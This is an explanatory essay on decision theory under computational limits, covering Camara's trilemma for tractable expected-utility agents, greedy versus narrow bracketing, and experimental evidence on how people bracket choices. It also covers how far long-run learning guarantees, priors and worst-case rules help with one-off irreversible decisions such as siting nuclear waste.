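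A tractable rule that obeys the axioms must have a utility function whose Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of choices. Conversely, if the Hadwiger number grows that slowly and utility is easy to calculate, dynamic bracketing finds the best combination in polynomial time on menus of separate choices. If the utility function is symmetric, either every pair of choices is linked or none is, so narrow bracketing is the only tractable rule that obeys the axioms.

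This result needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because the agent may receive advice before it sees the menu. The advice can be anything of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the menu's description. Camara assumes that solving a standard version of the satisfiability problem takes exponential time even with such advice.

### A hundred choices

These theorems describe agents that obey the axioms, but they don't show whether an agent should obey them. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the expected value of √(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ). Since this is intractable, it could follow a tractable rule that maximises some other utility function, or give up the axioms and look for a good approximation to its original goal.

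Camara's proof compares these two approaches on a simple menu. With 100 choices, it amounts to a wheel with 102 equal sectors. For each number i from 1 to 100, the agent picks one of two tickets:

- Ticket G pays 1 if the wheel stops at sector i.
- Ticket B pays 1 if the wheel stops at sector 101 or 102.

On its own merits, B is better every time, because it wins with probability 2/102 and G with probability 1/102. An agent that decides each matter separately therefore takes 100 B tickets. They all win together or not at all, so the total is 100 with probability 2/102 and otherwise 0. The expected payoff is

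(2/102) × √100 = 20/102 ≈ 0.20.

An agent following a greedy rule also makes its choices one at a time, but it takes into account what it has already picked and assumes that later choices will pay nothing. At each step it takes the ticket that gives the higher expected payoff when combined with those it has already picked.

| Step | Expected payoff with B | Expected payoff with G | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
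| 1 | 2/102 | 1/102 | B |
| 2 | 2√2/102 ≈ 2.83/102 | 3/102 | G |
| 3 | 3.83/102 | 4/102 | G |
| … | … | … | G |
| 100 | 100.83/102 | 101/102 | G |

At step 2, another B would raise the total from 1 to 2 in two sectors, which adds 2 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.83 to the numerator. G wins in a sector where the agent has nothing yet, so it adds 1. The same comparison holds at every later step, so the agent ends up with one B and 99 G tickets and an expected payoff of 101/102 ≈ 0.99.

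With b tickets of type B, the payoff is (2√b + 100 − b)/102, which is highest when b is 1 and lowest when b is 100. The agent that judged each ticket separately therefore picked the worst combination. The gap between the best and worst payoffs widens as the number of choices grows.

| Number of choices | Each on its own merits | Greedy rule | First as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.990 | 19.8% |
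| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.9999 | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.999999 | 0.2% |

### Three properties that do not fit together

Dynamic bracketing does not avoid the problem. Suppose an agent's utility function links some of its 1,000 choices, but the choices can be sorted into ten groups with no links within a group. At least one group contains 100 or more choices. Suppose 100 of these are used for the wheel, and each of the other 900 choices has a single option that pays 0. The agent's utility is now a sum of separate terms, so if it prefers 1 to 0 on each of the 100 choices, it takes 100 B tickets. (If it mostly prefers 0 to 1, a similar menu makes it choose tickets that never pay.) Because a tractable rule that obeys the axioms allows so few links, the largest group keeps growing as the number of choices increases.

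Camara therefore proves a trilemma. For many objectives, including the square root of the total, no choice rule has all three of the following properties:

- It is tractable.
- It obeys the expected utility axioms.
- It guarantees some fixed fraction of the best expected payoff, however many choices there are.

The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. This means that no polynomial-time machine can solve every problem in NP, even with advice of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the one used for the theorem on dynamic bracketing.

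The menu with the wheel is an easy problem, since spreading the tickets out is clearly better. But an agent that obeys the axioms can spread them out only if its utility function makes the choices interact. It must then maximise that same function on every other menu, including menus that encode logical formulas. To keep its problems tractable, the agent must do without most interactions, even where they would be easy to handle.

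### Why the greedy rule guarantees half

The greedy rule is tractable and always earns at least half of the best expected payoff on menus of separate choices if the objective is easy to calculate, a better result on one choice never lowers the payoff, and returns diminish. Diminishing returns here means that the same gain never adds more to the payoff when the agent already has more.

Let V₀ be the best expected payoff available at the start, and Vᵢ the best still available after the agent has made its first i greedy choices. The greedy rule's final payoff is Vₙ. Let Δᵢ be the amount that the greedy pick adds at step i. Camara shows that

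Vᵢ₋₁ − Vᵢ ≤ Δᵢ.

To see why, take the best plan available before step i and replace its option for choice i with the greedy pick. This loses at most what the plan's option was contributing. Because returns diminish, that option contributes no more to the full plan than it would have added at step i, and the greedy pick added at least as much as any option could have. Summing over all steps gives

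V₀ − Vₙ ≤ Δ₁ + … + Δₙ = Vₙ,

so Vₙ is at least half of V₀.

The rule can come close to this limit. Suppose an agent can eat only one piece of fruit, and a coin lands heads 51% of the time. The agent first chooses whether to receive an apple on heads or on tails, and then whether to receive an orange on heads. The greedy rule takes the apple on heads, after which the orange adds nothing, so the agent eats with probability 0.51. If it had taken the apple on tails and the orange on heads, it would have been certain to eat. The greedy rule would have found this plan if it had started with the orange.

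### Can a trader exploit the better rule?

A defender of the axioms can point out that the greedy rule violates only continuity. One can describe it as ranking lotteries by the payoff from the first choice alone, using the first two choices to break ties, then the first three, and so on. This ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, so the sure-loss argument doesn't apply to it. (Nor does Chambers and Echenique's theorem that nearly obeying the axioms puts an agent near some expected utility function, since their theorem requires continuity.)

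Camara answers that better rules break more of the axioms. When the payoff is the highest of the xᵢ, as for the caterer, a rule that picks options partly at random guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best payoff. Another rule runs both the greedy rule and any tractable rule that obeys the axioms, then takes the result with the higher expected payoff, so it never does worse than either. But the utility function it seems to maximise changes from menu to menu.

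Applying the greedy ranking everywhere can also lead to bad choices in practice. Suppose an agent must choose between two complete packages, each covering all 100 choices. The first gives a 2% chance of 1 on the first choice and nothing on the other 99. The second gives a 1% chance of 1 on the first choice and a certain 1 on each of the others. The greedy ranking puts the first package on top because it is better on the first choice. If the objective is the square root of the total, the agent would turn down an expected payoff of about 9.95 for one of 0.02. The guarantee of one half doesn't cover this case, because the agent makes one choice between packages, not 100 separate choices.

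A sensible agent would compare the two packages directly and use the greedy rule only on long menus, but its choices would then be inconsistent. In the fruit example, it picks the plan worth 0.51 from the menu but would accept a straight swap for the plan worth 1. A trader could charge it up to 0.49 for the swap without leaving it worse off than before.

To exploit the agent, the trader would have to lead it back to the worse plan. The agent can prevent this by always comparing a new offer, after any fee, with what it already holds and keeping whichever has the higher expected payoff. Its holdings then never get worse in expectation, so no series of trades can bring it back to the same package with less money. Its comparisons between pairs of packages obey all four axioms. The only requirement it drops is picking the best package from every long menu. The sure-loss argument therefore supports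 the axioms as standards for comparing options the agent has found, but it doesn't show that the agent must find the best one.

This protection works only if the agent can tell what a package is worth. Camara assumes that menus describe lotteries plainly, but gives an example in which a company says its profits will be high if a certain travelling salesman problem has a short enough solution. An investor who cannot solve the problem cannot compare the company's shares with cash, just as the bettor cannot compare a remote digit of pi with 0.6.

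Traders have limited computing power too. If an agent's only inconsistencies concern menus that are very hard to analyse, a trader may be unable to find them. Logical induction relies on this limit and rules out exploitation only by efficient traders, while a BRIA can lose money repeatedly as long as its average loss goes to zero. But a trader may have more computing power than the agent, or may have spent months preparing an offer that the agent has to answer in a minute.

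### Worst cases and the choice of zero

The trilemma is a worst-case result. Every tractable rule that obeys the axioms does badly on some menus, but one could object that the agent may never face those menus. Camara thinks this objection counts against the usual definition of rationality, which requires the best choice every time. Suppose an algorithm finds the best choice within a minute on 99% of menus but takes a year on the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and, if it has not finished, pick something reasonable. This seems sensible, but it violates the usual definition. Anyone who wants to set rare cases aside therefore has to relax that definition as well.

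Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reports that complexity theory identifies which instances of a problem are more difficult, and that human performance and effort appear to match that difficulty.

The approximation ratio is a bigger problem because it depends on an arbitrary choice of which payoff counts as zero. Camara assumes that the payoff is 0 when every xᵢ is 0 and is never negative. If the agent also receives 100 regardless of what it chooses, the separate choices on the wheel achieve more than 99% of the best payoff.

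Measuring how far a choice is from the worst option to the best removes the dependence on where zero is. On the wheel, deciding each matter separately scores 0% and the greedy rule scores 100%. But under this measure the greedy rule is no longer guaranteed to score at least one half. In the fruit example, the worst plan is the apple on tails without the orange, which is worth 0.49, so the greedy rule's 0.51 is only 4% of the way from worst to best. Camara's combined rule is easier to defend because, for any choice of zero, it never does worse than the rule that obeys the axioms and sometimes does better.

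### How people bracket their choices

If people have limited computing power, we would expect many of them to decide related matters separately, which is called narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, tested this in three experiments, in which people invested money, divided money between two strangers, or shopped for imaginary fruit. The choices of 40–43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing, and those of 0–16% with broad bracketing, which means treating all parts of a decision as one. After adjusting for the range of behaviour each model allows, narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants.

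One of the investment decisions had two parts, and participants received the total from both:

| | Tokens to invest | Each token pays if a die shows 1–3 | Each token pays if it shows 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 10 | $1 in asset A | $1.20 in asset B |
| Part 2 | 16 | $1 in asset C | $1 in asset D |

A cautious person who considers both parts together puts all 10 tokens of part 1 in B, then 14 tokens in C and 2 in D. This pays $14 whatever the die shows. The most common choice was to put 4 tokens in A and 6 in B, then 8 each in C and D. It pays $12 or $15.20, an average of $13.60, so it is riskier and pays less on average. Only one of the 99 participants came close to the safe $14.

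In the shopping experiment, the experimenters set the payoff function, so they could measure how much money people lost by bracketing narrowly. Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers on the two-part decisions.

In an online version with 200 people, they also tried to help participants by telling some to examine both parts before choosing and showing some of them the two parts side by side. Neither had a significant effect, and only two of the 200 bracketed broadly. When the parts were on separate tabs, 28 of 102 people opened both tabs before making their final choices in each two-part decision, but 21 of those 28 still bracketed narrowly.

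These results are evidence that people bracket narrowly, but not that they should, or that intractability is the cause. The investment decision allows only 11 × 17 = 187 combinations. Camara's theorems concern how running time grows with the number of choices, so they place no limit on a decision with two parts. People may be applying a habit that suits larger problems, or may not realise how much they could gain.

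An older experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows that narrow bracketing can even lead to a sure loss. People made two choices together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people took the certain gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. This combination, chosen by 73%, gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Together, the two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one. Ellis and Freeman report that in a later version with real payments, 28% chose the worse combination and 11% chose the better one.

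Someone who makes this mistake can obey all four axioms. Their utility function would add one term for the first result to another for the second, as in Camara's theorem. They lose $10 because their preferences treat the two results as different goods, although both are money. Obeying the axioms therefore protects an agent from sure losses only if its utility function reflects what it cares about.

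The greedy rule often helps someone who cannot consider all their choices together, and it takes little computation. On 100 choices with two options each, it requires 200 evaluations, the same as judging every option separately. In the investment decision, a person who had put 4 tokens in A and 6 in B could allow for this in part 2 by putting 10 in C and 6 in D. They would receive $14 or $13.20 instead of $12 or $15.20. The average is still $13.60, but most of the risk is gone.

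## What long-run guarantees say about a single decision

The greedy rule works for an agent that knows what its options are worth. An agent without this knowledge can learn which rules to follow if it faces many decisions, but sometimes it has to make a single decision immediately. Oesterheld et al. give the example of betting with colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They write that a theory of what odds to accept in practice, or of how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, "cannot exist".

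### Why no theory can set the odds

Oesterheld and colleagues do not prove this, but there are good reasons to believe it. Any method that finishes within ten hours gets some yes-or-no questions wrong. On each of those questions, a program that stores the right answer does better and takes almost no time. For Goldbach's conjecture, for example, either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" gives the right answer. So no method is best on every problem, and anyone trying to identify the best program for a particular problem would first have to solve it. One could instead ask for the method that does best on average, but someone would have to decide which problems to include and how much weight to give each.

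Learning theories avoid this difficulty by considering an endless series of problems, since no agent can store infinitely many answers. But their guarantees allow any behaviour at the start. A BRIA, for example, must not overestimate its rewards in the long run and must test hypotheses that promise higher rewards. If its first million choices were changed to the worst available options, it would still meet this criterion, provided later problems and rewards did not depend on those choices. After a billion rounds, the bad start would have lowered its average reward by at most 0.001. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave reasonably only "in the limit", in exchange for a criterion that designers know how to meet.

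An agent also can't generally tell when the bad start is over. Someone who calls Goldbach's conjecture true until a counterexample turns up will change their mind at most once and eventually be right forever. Someone who calls it false for a million years and then adopts the same rule will also eventually be right forever. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a guarantee that an agent will eventually settle on an answer gives no computable limit on when it will last change its mind.

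The laws of probability help only a little in setting odds on an unproven mathematical claim. In September 2026, the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026). In the weaker version, every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, such as 20 = 8 + 12, where 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. The original conjecture implies the weaker one, because a prime has exactly one prime factor. After the proof, a bettor who treats both claims as ordinary uncertain facts should therefore divide their probability for the original by their earlier probability for the weaker version. Someone who started at 0.90 for the original and 0.96 for the weaker version moves to about 0.94 for the original, and someone who started at 0.30 and 0.60 moves to 0.50.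 Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree about the odds.

A theory that includes a prior, meaning a set of starting probabilities, can therefore recommend odds. Doing so without a prior or some similar assumption seems impossible.

### Is good performance enough?

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that "good performance" cannot replace such assumptions. They consider several things the phrase could mean.

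Avoiding sure losses is one possible standard for a single decision, but it excludes very little, because an agent can meet it with any prior. The agent can even use a set of probability distributions, reject a plan only if some other plan is better under every distribution in the set, and choose freely among the rest.

One commenter on *Winning isn't enough* objected that nobody considers avoiding sure losses a complete guide to action. Another thought that avoiding sure losses might provide more guidance than it seems to. Suppose a donor cannot tell whether a cause does good or harm, and will soon read a report that has an even chance of favouring it. Giving $2,000 only after a favourable report costs the same on average as giving $1,000 regardless, but the money is given only when the cause looks better. The donor can therefore rank these two plans without knowing whether giving is better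 than not giving. This is a good reply where such plans exist. But the donor may still be unable to compare either plan with doing something else, and the average amounts no longer match exactly if the chance of a favourable report is itself vague.

Good performance could also mean doing well in the long run. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that people often cannot observe the outcomes they care about, and that some mistakes leave no chance to try again. A defender of the long-run standard can reply that some guarantees hold after a known number of rounds. The decisions in a series also need not resemble one another, so a government could treat its hardest choice as one of the thousands it makes.

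A single decision hardly affects a long-run average. Exp4's regret bound is 526 for 10,000 rounds with two options, 1,000 advisers and a maximum reward of 1 per round. Suppose one decision has a reward of 1 at stake, a million times more than each of the others. The other 9,999 are then worth about 0.01 in total. The agent can't lose more than about 1.01, so a bound of 526 is useless.

A third possibility is to follow methods that have worked before. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that past success is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it work is still present. For example, someone who judges character well by instinct should not pick stocks by instinct. The agent has to decide which past cases are relevant, and the record of successes does not show which ones are.

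They conclude that agents also need principles that do not rest on performance, such as giving symmetrical possibilities equal weight or preferring simpler hypotheses. A reader replying to Clifton on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people keep these principles only because they have worked. People would probably drop a principle that kept misleading them, but the rule "prefer simple hypotheses until 2027 and complicated ones afterwards" has the same record as "prefer simple hypotheses", so the record cannot be the whole reason for choosing between them.

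Finally, a theory could perform well by giving the right answer in clear cases. Clifton and DiGiovanni doubt that this should matter to anyone who judges actions by their consequences. Their argument seems weaker here, because it is hard to see how anyone could assess a theory of bounded choice without such cases. Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, rely on the intuition that an agent should take the certain 0.6 over a bet on a remote digit of pi. But such intuitions don't determine what an agent should do when the right answer is unclear.

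### A trader and a government

If a trader makes 10,000 similar bets and learns each result the next day, the trader's prior soon matters very little. Suppose one trader starts out believing that the bets win 50% of the time and gives this belief the weight of 2 observations, while another starts at 10% and gives it the weight of 100. After 5,300 wins in 10,000 bets, the first estimates the chance of winning at 53.0% and the second at 52.6%.

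Suppose a government has to choose between two sites for a permanent store of nuclear waste. Once it seals the store, nobody can reopen it, and a leak would appear only after thousands of years. A store that holds is worth 100 and one that leaks is worth 0. Geologists agree that site B has a 70% chance of holding, but for site A they can defend any figure from 60% to 95%.

| How the government decides | Site A | Site B | Choice |
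|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with 80% for site A | 80 | 70 | A |
| Expected value, with 65% for site A | 65 | 70 | B |
| Highest expected value in the worst case | 60 | 70 | B |
| Smallest possible shortfall from the better site | 10 | 25 | A |
| Exclude only a site that is worse on every figure | 60 to 95 | 70 | Either |

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write that after an agent excludes options that are never better and sometimes worse than another, no single way of choosing among the rest is best. There are at most "reasonable" ways, and in this example those ways lead to different choices.

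The worst-case rule lets an agent choose without a single prior, but an agent that could have learned from experience can do worse by following it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes two slot machines whose chances of paying can change at every step. An agent that follows the worst-case rule stays with the safer machine even if the other keeps paying more. This is reasonable if past payouts reveal nothing about the next one, but the trader would be ignoring useful evidence by following the same rule.

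*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones, so one of two permissible options may still have more in its favour. Site A is better for every figure above 70%, which is most of the range. But treating this as a reason to choose Site A requires weighting the figures, which is close to adopting a prior.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes ignoring effects on those people for whom the agent cannot tell which option is better. In its example, a donor chooses between a malaria charity and one that grants wishes to sick children, whose direct benefits are worth 10 and 1 respectively. Once the donor includes possible effects on future resources, the malaria charity's total value could be anywhere from −60 to 15, compared with 6 for the other, so either choice is permissible.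 Ignoring the future effects favours the malaria charity. For nuclear waste, though, this approach would ignore effects on the people the store is mainly meant to protect, and the government might choose the site that is cheaper to build.

The main proposals for bounded choice all give the trader some guidance, but they require more of the government:

| Proposal | Advice to the trader | Advice to the government | What the government must add |
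|---|---|---|---|
| Approximating the Bayesian ideal | Start with a reasonable prior and update it | Choose by the prior | A prior |
| Counting the cost of thinking | Stop studying a bet when the time is worth more elsewhere | Stop surveying when the cost exceeds the expected gain | A cost function and a prior |
| Bounded optimality | Use the program that does best on such bets | Use the program that does best on such choices | A reference class, meaning a set of similar problems and their probabilities |
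| Satisficing | Adjust the standard as results come in | Take the first site that meets the standard | A standard, with no results to correct it |
| Regret minimisation and BRIAs | Follow rules that keep doing well | Follow the designer's starting weights | A set of rules and their starting weights or order |

In its first round, the BRIA auction with allowances of 1/(t × i²) follows the first hypothesis on the designer's list if that hypothesis promises more than 0.25, because every other hypothesis has at most 0.25 to bid. For a single decision, the order of the list therefore acts much like a prior.

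### Irreversible mistakes

The government would face the same difficulty even if it lasted long enough to see the result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't guarantee a good outcome. Some definitions of regret hide this problem because they evaluate each choice from the situation the agent is already in. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, because nothing it does can make any difference.

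Plaut and colleagues find that researchers avoid this problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable, that the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or that it can ask for help. Their own agent asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones. Over time, its average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less and less often. This could work for a trainee surgeon. The government can consult geologists, but none of them has observed how a sealed store behaves over ten thousand years.

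*One counterexample is enough*, a forum reply to DiGiovanni, recommends focusing less on predicting the future and more on preserving the ability to correct predictions. The government could follow this advice by building a store from which later generations can retrieve the waste. This is sensible if such a store is available and reasonably safe, but comparing its risks with those of a sealed store again requires probabilities.

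### Guarantees after a known number of rounds

A bound that holds after a fixed number of rounds is more useful to the trader than one that holds only in the limit. The BRIA auction has a fixed-round bound on overestimation, but not on missed opportunities. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list reliably earns 0.2, the tenth could reliably earn 0.9, and the rest are useless. With the same allowances, the tenth first outbids the first after about 270 million rounds. Until then the agent earns 0.7 less per round than it could, even though it overestimates nothing.

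*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) distinguishes policies that become optimal in the limit from policies that are probably near-optimal after a finite number of samples. It reports that the second guarantee is not available in general for goals about what happens over time, such as "never touch the fence". If a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of touching the fence at each step, a test of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of missing the danger, but the machine will almost certainly touch the fence if it runs forever.

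### Results for limited feedback

Researchers have also worked out how much an agent can learn when it does not see all its results. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, describe four classes of repeated problems:

- In trivial problems, one action is best whatever happens, so regret can be zero.
- In easy problems, the lowest achievable regret grows like √T over T rounds.
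- In hard problems, it grows like T^(2/3).
- In hopeless problems, it may grow in proportion to T, so the agent may never improve.

Ignoring constants, √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds and T^(2/3) is about 464. In one of their examples, a spam filter can learn whether a message was spam only by asking the recipient, which incurs a loss. By their definitions, this problem is hard if that loss is more than half the loss from a mistake, because asking is then worthwhile only for what the filter learns. A government that chose thousands of waste sites but never found out which ones leaked would face a hopeless problem, so repetition alone would not help.

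Some earlier methods achieved these rates with feasible computations, but only under strong assumptions about how the probability of each outcome depends on the circumstances. A more general method had to solve a problem with no known fast algorithm in each round. Balagopalan and colleagues achieve the same rates feasibly for a much wider range of models, though they still assume that the true pattern is among the models the agent considers. For hopeless problems, *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) credits the economist Aldo Rustichini with a weaker notion of regret that still allows useful guarantees. This notion is close to the worst-case rule because it compares the agent's performance with what the agent could have secured in the worst case consistent with its feedback.

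More data of the same kind cannot make up for missing information. Dominitz and Manski report that 67.1% of households responded to the main US labour survey in July 2025. Suppose 60% of those households had some characteristic. The share among all households could then be anywhere from 40% to 73%, and surveying more households at the same response rate would not narrow this range. Assuming that the share among households that did not respond differs by at most 10 percentage points narrows the range to between 57% and 63%. Assuming no difference gives exactly 60%. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible answers, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". A stronger assumption could also narrow the geologists' range for site A, as could a new kind of evidence, such as a record of how water has moved through the rock.

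### Arguing for a set of hypotheses

The agent also needs a reason to consider one set of hypotheses instead of another. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) calls a set learnable if some learner's worst-case regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives an argument for simple sets that does not assume that the truth is simple. Suppose an agent tests H rules for answering yes-or-no questions on m past cases. A standard bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on those cases is within

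√(ln(2H/δ) / (2m))

of its true error rate. With 1,000 cases, 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 7 percentage points. With 2^300 rules, it is about 33. An agent that wants its test results to be reliable therefore has a reason to start with a smaller set. If all the rules in the set are bad, the results will probably reveal this too.

The argument requires past and future cases to be independent draws from the same source. This is plausible for the trader's bets, but the government cannot use the argument unless it can find comparable sites. Sterkenburg also warns that the guarantee applies before the agent sees the cases. Concluding afterwards that the rule the agent picked is probably accurate requires a further step.

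Preferring a small set of rules is also different from believing that simple rules are more likely to be true. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious basis for that belief. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats a preference for simple individual functions as a substantive assumption that includes the choice of language, since a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. A designer who lists a BRIA's hypotheses from the shortest program to the longest makes such an assumption. The trader's results can eventually correct a bad ordering, but the government would have to defend the ordering before it chose a site.
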